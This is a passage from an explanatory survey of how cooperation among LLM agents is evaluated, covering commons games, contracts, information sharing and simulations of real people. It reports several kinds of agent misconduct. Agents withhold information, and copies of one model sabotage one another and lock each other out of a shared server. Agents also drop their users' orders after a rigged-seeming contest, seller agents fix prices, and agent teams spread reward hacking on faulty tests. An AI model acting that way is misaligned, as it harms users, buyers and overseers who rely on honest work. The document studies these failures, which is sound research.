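A group also does badly if its members believe false information. To test this, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but because the scouts' areas overlapped, the lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

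Anthropic compared the agent with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. Suppose route A takes 40 minutes and route B takes 50. Two honest scouts report 40 minutes for route A, and the liar reports 85. The average is 55, so "trust everyone" wrongly takes route B. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's report and takes route A. The first policy sets a minimum standard that requires no judgement about sources, and the second shows what an agent could achieve by comparing reports.

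As the liar lied more often, Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy.

Making agents more sceptical in general would help with the lying scout but hurt in a hidden profile. If a developer told agents to accept a claim only when two sources support it, the agent choosing a route would reject the false report of 85 minutes. But each fact about the Mill has only one source, so the agents choosing a venue would reject one another's facts and the Grand would win 3–1 again. If the developer told agents to believe everyone instead, they would accept the facts about the Mill, but also the lie about route A.

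A better rule would be to reject claims that other witnesses contradict and accept claims that nobody else was in a position to confirm. An agent following it would reject the liar's claim, which two scouts who saw route A contradict, and accept the claim that the Mill is quieter, which nobody contradicts. The rule would not catch a liar that lied only about things no one else had seen. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so an agent can be good at both kinds of judgement.

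Lack of trust also explains only part of why agents fail on hidden-profile tasks. In HiddenBench, agents mostly failed to state the facts they held, and making the listeners less sceptical would not fix that.

### When sharing is free

An agent in a hidden profile task may keep quiet because it doesn't realise that the others lack its information. In other tasks, an agent knows what information it needs but has to find out who has it. *LLM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark that tests this in simulated organisations of 2 to 20 people. The agent has to identify the right colleagues, question them and put together an answer for its user.

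*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, by Yadav, Black and Sourbut, removes both difficulties. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Senders keep their own copy of the information, so they lose nothing by sharing, and every agent is prompted to maximise the whole system's revenue.

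The best strategy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that followed this strategy completed an average of 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

To find out whether agents were unwilling to share information or unable to do the work, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, which only had to send pieces and submit tasks. A low score in this condition suggests that agents withhold information. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to request information and submit tasks. A low score here suggests that they are bad at the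 work.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when the system sent the replies for them, so they could clearly ask for information and submit tasks. Their problem was sending information to other agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sent what others needed but were bad at asking for what they needed.

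The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. A keyword search found language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's notes and in none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the rules said nothing about trading.

The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is much weaker. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when requests were automated, which should make things easier for a willing agent. But in normal runs it sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. With requests automated, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks it was ready to submit, down from 95%, and failing to submit a finished task is not withholding. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

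### Two remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried to fix each problem. They told agents that were bad at the work the three steps of the best strategy. They paid agents that withheld information $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task earned. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
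| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 |

The bonus worked best for o3, as one would expect if its agents saw no reason to share. Explicit steps worked best for DeepSeek-R1, which had fallen short at both making and answering requests. But they also worked best for GPT-5-mini, which had looked unwilling to share when requests were automated. Its agents may have been willing to help but not realised that the best way was to answer requests promptly. The remedy that works best for a model therefore suggests why its agents failed to share, but doesn't prove it.

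### Could the setup explain the withholding?

The prompt showed every agent a board with each agent's revenue, which may have encouraged them to compete. The researchers tested a version that hid the board, along with public system messages and the agents' earlier notes. This raised o3's average only from 34 to 42 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance, so the board was probably not the main cause.

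A more serious problem is that the prompt omitted the rule that senders keep a copy of what they send. An agent that expected to lose a piece by sending it might sensibly finish its own task first. One o3 note fits this explanation: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents could have worked out the rule from the directory, which still listed senders as holders of the pieces they had sent, but they may not have noticed.

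When explicitly told to send whatever others requested, o3 still reached only 31% of the ceiling, and with the bonus it reached 49%. These results make it less likely that o3 simply misunderstood the goal, but it may not have realized that agents keep a copy of what they send. An evaluator could check by adding "You keep a copy of everything you send" to the prompt. If o3 agents then shared freely, the original test mostly measured confusion about the rules. If they still held back, the case that they were unwilling to share would be much stronger.

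## Testing agents whose interests conflict

Unlike sharing a copy of some information, catching fewer fish or letting a rival keep a server requires an agent to give something up. The agent may therefore decline to cooperate even when it knows how. In these mixed-motive tasks, an evaluator needs to know whether agents can reach a deal and keep it, and how the deal affects people outside it.

### One extra catch

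Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If one fisher instead takes 20 tons in the first month, only 40 remain, and they grow back to 80. To refill the lake, everyone then has to cut back to 6 tons for a month before returning to 10.

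| Catch over 12 months | Greedy fisher | Each of the others | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 tons every month | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| One fisher takes 20 tons in the first month | 126 | 116 | 590 |
| Everyone takes 20 tons in the first month | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The greedy fisher finishes 6 tons ahead and the group finishes 10 tons behind. If all five give in to the same temptation, the lake is empty after a month and each ends up with a sixth of what restraint would have earned. (The table ignores one complication, which is that fishers who knew the twelfth month was the last would have reason to empty the lake then.)

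### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this lake into a test called GovSim. Five agents running the same model choose their catches privately and at the same time. The program then publishes every catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run counts as surviving if the fishery lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

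Each model had 15 runs. GPT-4o survived 53.3% of them, Claude 3 Opus 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo 40% and Qwen-110B 20%. Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month or soon after, as in the last row of the table.

Greed doesn't fully explain these failures. Many agents may not have foreseen what their catches would do to the lake, which is a failure of competence rather than willingness. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch with no group involved, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable amount also survived longer.

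Piatti and colleagues tried to fix this with universalisation, the idea in moral philosophy that one should ask "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which agents otherwise had to calculate for themselves, so the number may have helped more than the moral reasoning. A control that gave agents only the number would help separate the two effects.

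Discussion also helped. The four models with the best survival rates overused the resource by 22% more without it. But the groups' agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

Later results are mixed. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the extra sentence, while small ones needed it. In mixed groups, agents running the stronger DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4o-mini agents towards similar restraint. These experiments used only three to five runs per setup.

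Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the game harder for eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs 7 units per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover them. When the lake could easily feed all five agents, groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75% when agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, but the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because of the 7-unit requirement, neither figure is comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, but many groups still failed at a task that should have been manageable.

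Predicting what others will do does not reliably stop agents from overusing a shared resource. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents running Qwen3.5-35B played GovSim without exchanging messages. Agents that chose the most useful action lasted 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average, and agents that first predicted the others' catches lasted 32.2%. The researchers argue that an agent expecting the others to take fish has a reason to take them first. Agents that worked out how the group should divide the resource, and then took their own share, lasted 85.2% of the rounds.

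All of these fishers have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal.

### Changing the rules

Foresight is enough to show a fisher that overfishing is bad for the group, but it doesn't remove the 6-ton advantage. Rules can. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several kinds of rule in four games:

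- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay for something that benefits all of them.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both start from the lower one, and $2 passes from the player who named the higher price to the player who named the lower. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.

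The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. They then added one of four mechanisms, which are easiest to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the repeated game, the same two agents play another round with probability 0.8 after each round, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. An agent that always cooperates earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10, while one that always defects earns an average of 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.

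In games with reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round, and that partner can see what the agent did in recent rounds. The payoff calculation is the same as in repeated play with one partner, but only if new partners are willing to punish an agent for defecting against someone else.

Mediation lets agents delegate their moves to a third party. The mediator might promise to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. Two agents that delegate then earn 2 each, while an agent that tries to exploit a delegating partner earns 1 because the mediator defects.

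With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose a defector has to pay the other player 2. An agent's own payoffs change as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates, with contract | Partner defects, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. With it, cooperating does.

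The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, voted on them, and could still refuse the winning proposal. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

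| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, selfish players can sustain full cooperation under any of these mechanisms, but reputation performed surprisingly poorly. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, while agents must interpret a history of past games, and a longer history may only add clutter. Tewolde also warns that the study tried only one or two versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour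 might do much better.

### Crediting the model or the rules

The same six models went from 0.07 to 0.80 when they could make contracts, so the rules explain most of that change, but not all of it, because the models wrote the contracts themselves. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weak model can do well if its partner drafts a sensible agreement.

Rankings also depend on the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86 under mediation, close to the top, but only 0.56 under contracts, where it was sometimes too generous to models that occasionally defected. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts. A score above 1 means that an agent earned more than it would have under full cooperation, and its partner may have earned less as a result. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, and it had the lowest score in that setting, −0.13,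 because others exploited it. Because these scores measure how much an agent earns, they shouldn't be read as measures of how cooperative it is.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seats five agents around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, none can eat. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents got stuck in 90% of runs when they acted simultaneously without messages. One round of messages lowered this only to 86.7%, but three rounds before each move lowered it to 0%. A prompt telling agents in alternate seats to start with different forks also lowered it to 0%. Agents that moved at random got stuck in only 13.3% of runs, so the model's default behaviour was worse than chance.

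A rule that helps one model may not help another. Taking turns stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash agents from getting stuck, but Claude Opus 4.5 agents still got stuck in 60% of runs, mostly because they kept waiting. Evaluators should therefore report each cooperation score with the model and rules used, and test several models under each set of rules before crediting the model or the rules.

Some prompts induce cooperation without changing the payoffs. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told agents how similar their partner was to them. Without this information, every recent model in the study defected in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine models switched to full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%, reasoning that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. But Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores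 that were random noise, and an agent that cooperates because of such scores would be easy to fool.

### Alliances that form and break

Contracts in *CoopEval* are binding, but many real promises aren't. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a war game, inspired by the board game Risk, in which nothing enforces agreements. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two specific regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Each can open one private negotiation per turn and can send troops to help a rival. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end. The Concordia contest also tested mixed motives, but its scenarios were shorter and left less time for alliances to change.

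Six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, played from the same starting positions as 40 human participants.

| | Humans | Average of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The humans bargained harder than the models, walking away from more negotiations and rarely promising troops. Humans and the average model differed only slightly in how reliably they kept agreements, and that difference could be due to chance. But Gemini kept significantly more of its agreements than the humans did, and won about as often.

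O'Neill and colleagues then changed the prompts. Preventing agents from negotiating lowered their win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%, so alliances matter in this game. Telling agents to bargain more aggressively raised their win rate to 30.9%. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%, while the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. A test of this kind should report the share of agreements kept next to the win rate, because the win rate alone would make the deceptive agents look better at cooperation.

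### Three agents and one server

In the war game, agents know that they are rivals. Anthropic tested what happens when they find out by accident. Three copies of the same Claude model each received an order to rewrite the same program on the same server, but in three different programming languages. None knew at first that the others existed, and each run lasted up to four hours. At most one order could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended:

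- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** they were still in conflict when the time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly settled within two hours.

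These categories describe only how an episode ends. All the models quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Such an episode counts as a truce even though the agents may have done real damage before agreeing to it. The evaluator should also record what each agent did to the others' work and how long the server was unusable.

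### Giving up a user's order

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by testing which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust won, and the others abandoned their users' instructions. In one case, the Rust agent had privately reasoned that a performance test would probably favour Rust but look neutral enough for the others to accept.

There is a good case for calling this competent. As long as the agents fight, no user gets a working program, so a contest that gets one user a program is a Pareto improvement. The agents also found a criterion they could all check and abided by the result, which is a commitment.

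The agents gave up a choice that belonged to their users. One user might have needed TypeScript because nobody else on the team could maintain Rust, in which case speed was the wrong test. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement, but the client has to approve it. Similarly, an agent can reasonably stop work, repair any damage and propose a solution, but the users should decide which language to keep. Many of the truces ended with a request for a human to step in, which is a much better outcome than a contest the users never heard about, although both count as truces.

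It would be fairer to score agents on whether the program still works, whether each user knows that their order is on hold, and whether each user can still choose differently. An agent that withdraws and tells its user why may deserve a higher score than one that negotiates a clever deal without telling its user.

### Fixing prices

The server agents' deals could hurt the users they worked for, while cooperation between sellers can hurt people who have no agent in the game. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale, and told them to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

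Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price. Competition should push that price down towards 10, so to tell the two apart, the evaluator needs to measure how far above 10 it stays. Neither banning private messages nor reading them is enough to rule out collusion.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found a similar tendency when agents chose how much to produce. In this game, known as Cournot competition, sellers cooperate by producing less, which raises the price for buyers.

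### When cheating spreads

Agents can also help one another break rules without agreeing to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six models. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

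Only 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some teams started cheating without an example to copy, which Vaid traced to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

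Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. They may have learned from the record both a method that worked and what the team would tolerate.

Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But 82% of agents still cheated when the warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record.

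Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

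Copying a teammate's successful approach is usually good teamwork, and it helped Park and colleagues' teams solve puzzle games, but here it spread a forbidden shortcut. If the evaluator counts passed tests, the cheating teams look better than the honest ones, even though the person who wanted a working program is worse off.

### Whose welfare the score counts

Most cooperation scores are weighted sums of payoffs,

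W = Σ wᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is the payoff of person or agent i and wᵢ is its weight. Leaving someone out of the test gives them a weight of zero. For example, suppose buyers in a pricing game want 100 units and value each at 16, and the sellers' wholesale cost is 10.

| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 14 | 400 | 200 | 600 |

A price increase from 10 to 14 counts as highly successful cooperation if the evaluator considers only the sellers' interests, and as a serious failure if the evaluator considers only the buyers'. If everyone's interests count equally, the total stays the same unless some buyers decide not to buy at the higher price, in which case it falls. All three scores come from the same sales, so the evaluator still has to choose whose interests to count, even with better data.

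Even a score limited to the participants can fail to show which of them lost out, as the total value did in *Worse Together*. In a starker case, one version of Rehm's fishery, the lake shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of runs in which groups could pass laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving. Extended reasoning raised this to 27.5%, as did a starting reserve of 100 units.

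Extended reasoning and the reserve each produced 11 successes, but an agent that the others vote out doesn't count as starved. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning removed members, while ten of the 11 with the reserve kept all five. Agents' willingness to remove someone also depends on the ballot. In a controlled test, they approved the same kind of removal 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later.

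Before the first run, evaluators should list everyone the agents' decisions affect, including buyers, users and members the group might expel. They should then report each group's payoff separately from the total. Evaluators can still disagree about how to weigh the groups, but readers who prefer different weights can calculate another score from the same results.

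## Checking simulated people against real people

Unlike the tests so far, a simulation meant to predict people has to be checked against what people really did, including the times they forgot a meeting, overfished or let a partner down. An agent that cooperates better than the people it represents is therefore a less accurate simulation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that in experiments where players can repeatedly pay into a common fund, people typically start by contributing 40% to 60% of their money and contribute less as the game goes on. Agents that paid in everything in every round would be an excellent team, but they would not reproduce how people behave in that experiment.

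Believability ratings can't detect this kind of error, so the evaluator needs records of real people doing the same task.

### Interviewing a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 real adults in the United States. (Park also built Smallville.) The first version of the paper, titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o. A November 2026 revision repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the results below come from that revision unless stated otherwise.

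Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. The researchers took the script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so that they could not tailor the questions to their own tests. The interview begins with the person's life story and later covers social and political views. After each answer, a language model either generated a follow-up question or moved on.

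Participants then answered 44 questions about personality and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments from published psychology papers. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

A simulated participant is a prompt that contains the interview transcript, up to four questions and an instruction to answer as the interviewee would. The 2024 version also included notes that a language model wrote in the role of various experts. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of an economist who might comment that someone is cautious. The revision leaves these notes out because they did not improve the newer model's performance. Unlike the residents of Smallville, the simulated participants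 don't make daily plans or meet one another.

For comparison, the researchers also built versions from demographic facts alone (age, gender, race, ideology and party), from the person's answers to other survey questions, and from those answers plus the interview.

### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

People don't always agree with themselves. After two weeks, participants gave the same survey answer only 79.5% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to get every answer right. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

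normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's own consistency.

The simulations with both interviews and survey answers got 72.8% of answers right, for a normalised accuracy of 0.92 (72.8 / 79.5). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper's best-known result, 85%, is also a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The revision excludes 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. On the remaining questions, the GPT-4o simulations with interviews got 65.6% right, for a normalised accuracy of 0.83.

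A ratio near 1 can sound more impressive than it is, because random guessing gets 35.2% of the answers right, which already gives a normalised accuracy of 0.44. The best simulations, which used a lot of information about each person, got 72.8% right. They closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic version (60.4%) and people's own consistency (79.5%), since (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) = 0.65.

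Averaging can also inflate the ratio. On personality, the best simulations' scores correlated at 0.86 with people's own scores, and people's two sets of scores correlated at 0.95 with each other. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.91, but the reported normalised value is 1.00. The researchers apparently calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to people who answer inconsistently. If someone's own answers correlate at only 0.2 and their simulation reaches 0.6, their ratio is 3. Evaluators should therefore report the raw accuracy and the retest figure next to any normalised score, as the revised paper does.

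### Surveys compared with games

The economic games are the most relevant to cooperation. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and both roles in the trust game, all of which also appeared in *CoopEval*. In the public goods and trust games, they decided how much money to contribute, send or return. In the remaining game, the dictator game, a player divides $5 with someone who has no say.

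The errors in the last column are on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Prediction from | Survey answers right | Personality (correlation) | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | – | 0.39 |
| Average choice of all participants | – | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
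| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Interviews made the survey and personality predictions much more accurate but did not improve predictions of how people played the games. No version was clearly more accurate than assuming that everyone makes the average choice.

The 2024 simulations' seemingly better result on the games, a normalised correlation of 0.66, mostly reflects their ability to predict which games lead people in general to give more. Within a single game, the newer interview simulations' choices had an average correlation of only 0.11 with those of the people they represented, compared with 0.44 for people's own choices two weeks apart. Correcting for people's inconsistency raises the 0.11 only to 0.19.

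The average choices suggest where the errors come from. The last column shows what the model chose when the prompt contained no information about a person.

| | People | Interview and survey answers | Demographics | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent in the trust game | 68% | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| Money contributed in the public goods game | 74% | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 64% | 70% | 98% | 100% |

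The simulations cooperated too much in the Prisoner's Dilemma and too little in the other two games, so a general instruction to be more selfish or more generous would not fix both errors. Richer information brought their average close to that of real people in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hardly changed it in the other two games.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Training a Qwen model on other participants' answers and choices did not solve the problem either. The model's survey accuracy rose to 75.2%, but it then gave away 90% of its money in both the trust and public goods games.

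### Four levels of agreement

A simulation can match people at four levels: one person's answers, the average across people, how much people differ, and how an interaction unfolds. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicting individuals correctly can conflict with matching the average. If 64% of people cooperate, a simulation that predicts cooperation for everyone is right about 64% of them, although it contains no defectors. A simulation that predicts cooperation for a random 64% matches the average, but is right about individuals only 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 54% of the time. Similarly, in the study, adding interviews to the prompts lowered the simulated cooperation rate from 98% to 75%, much closer to people's, but the share of individuals predicted correctly fell from 63% to 60%.

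Averages can also be accurate without any information about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used no interviews or individual training records. On survey questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.6% when the researchers used the national result instead. Much of the accuracy therefore required no simulation.

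How much a group's members differ matters when someone wants to change the group. Suppose five members of a real group of ten always cooperate and five never do, while ten simulated members each cooperate half the time. Both groups average 50% cooperation. If the five least cooperative members left each group, the real group's average would rise to 100% and the simulated group's would stay at about 50%. In the economic games, the spread of choices among the best simulations was only 55% of the spread among people, and among simulations based on demographics alone it was 26%.

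Interaction adds another difficulty, because each choice affects what others do next. Two groups might both cooperate 40% of the time, one because its members copy their neighbours and the other because they choose at random. Adding a few determined cooperators would change the first group but not the second. Park and colleagues tested only single answers, which can't distinguish the two groups.

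### Groups of agents and groups of people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language model agents. In each round, every player in a network chooses to cooperate or defect, and that choice applies to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperate earn 7 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing, and if both defect, neither earns anything. The experiment used two networks, one where every player has four neighbours and one where players have between 2 and 16.

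The researchers tried nine open models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation in the first network came closest to people's. Its match on averages is therefore less impressive, but they did not select it for its spread or decision rules. As with people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and was similar in the two networks.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours: average cooperation | 36.8% | 29.1% |
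| Four neighbours: standard deviation between players | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 to 16 neighbours: average cooperation | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| 2 to 16 neighbours: standard deviation between players | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

In the first network, the agents varied far less than people did. In the second, their standard deviation was similar to that of people, but distributions with similar standard deviations can still differ. When the researchers compared the whole distributions, a simple program in which everyone cooperated at random at the average human rate matched people more closely than the agents did.

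The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. In the human experiment, the chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on the player's own last move. The agents' chance of cooperating often changed more sharply with the number of cooperating neighbours, and after a defection in the first network it changed in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with players that chose at random improved some of the other measures but did not correct these differences. The simulation might therefore give a rough forecast of cooperation in a similar experiment, but it would poorly predict the effect of changing who plays with whom.

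Agents can differ from people in shared-goal tasks too. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) used a version of the game in Riedl's experiment, where players' guesses must add up to a hidden target. It compared four models with 18 human groups from an earlier study, each with 2 to 17 people. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half the games, players learned by how much the total was wrong, and in the other half only whether it was too high or too low.

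Some model groups needed about as many rounds as human groups but adjusted their guesses differently. In groups of four to seven that were told the exact error, people needed an average of 8.7 rounds and DeepSeek-V3.1 agents needed 8.4. If the total was 20 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 15, while the average model group lowered it by about 28 and overshot the target.

In groups of 10 to 17 that learned the exact error, 19% of people also helped by keeping the same guess for an entire game, which left the others with fewer changing guesses to account for. No agent did this. Human groups got faster with practice, by about 0.6 rounds per game with exact feedback and 0.9 without it, but most of the models showed no clear improvement.

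When groups of two or three learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents finished in 6.7 rounds and people in 9.3. The agents' faster finish would count as a success in an evaluation of teamwork, but as an error of 2.6 rounds in an evaluation of how accurately they simulate people.

Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might behave more like people. Park and colleagues' results with Opus 5.5 don't settle the question, because their simulated participants never interacted.

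### The dispute over validation

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argue that language models make simulated societies harder to check against real ones. Social scientists have built simulated societies from simple rules since the 1970s, and have long had trouble showing that the same rules are at work in real life. With language models, researchers can't read the rules, and the same prompt can produce different behaviour.

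Larooij and Törnberg also point out that models tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group, and may repeat events from their training data instead of simulating them. For example, a simulated electorate could "predict" a past election only because the result was in that data.

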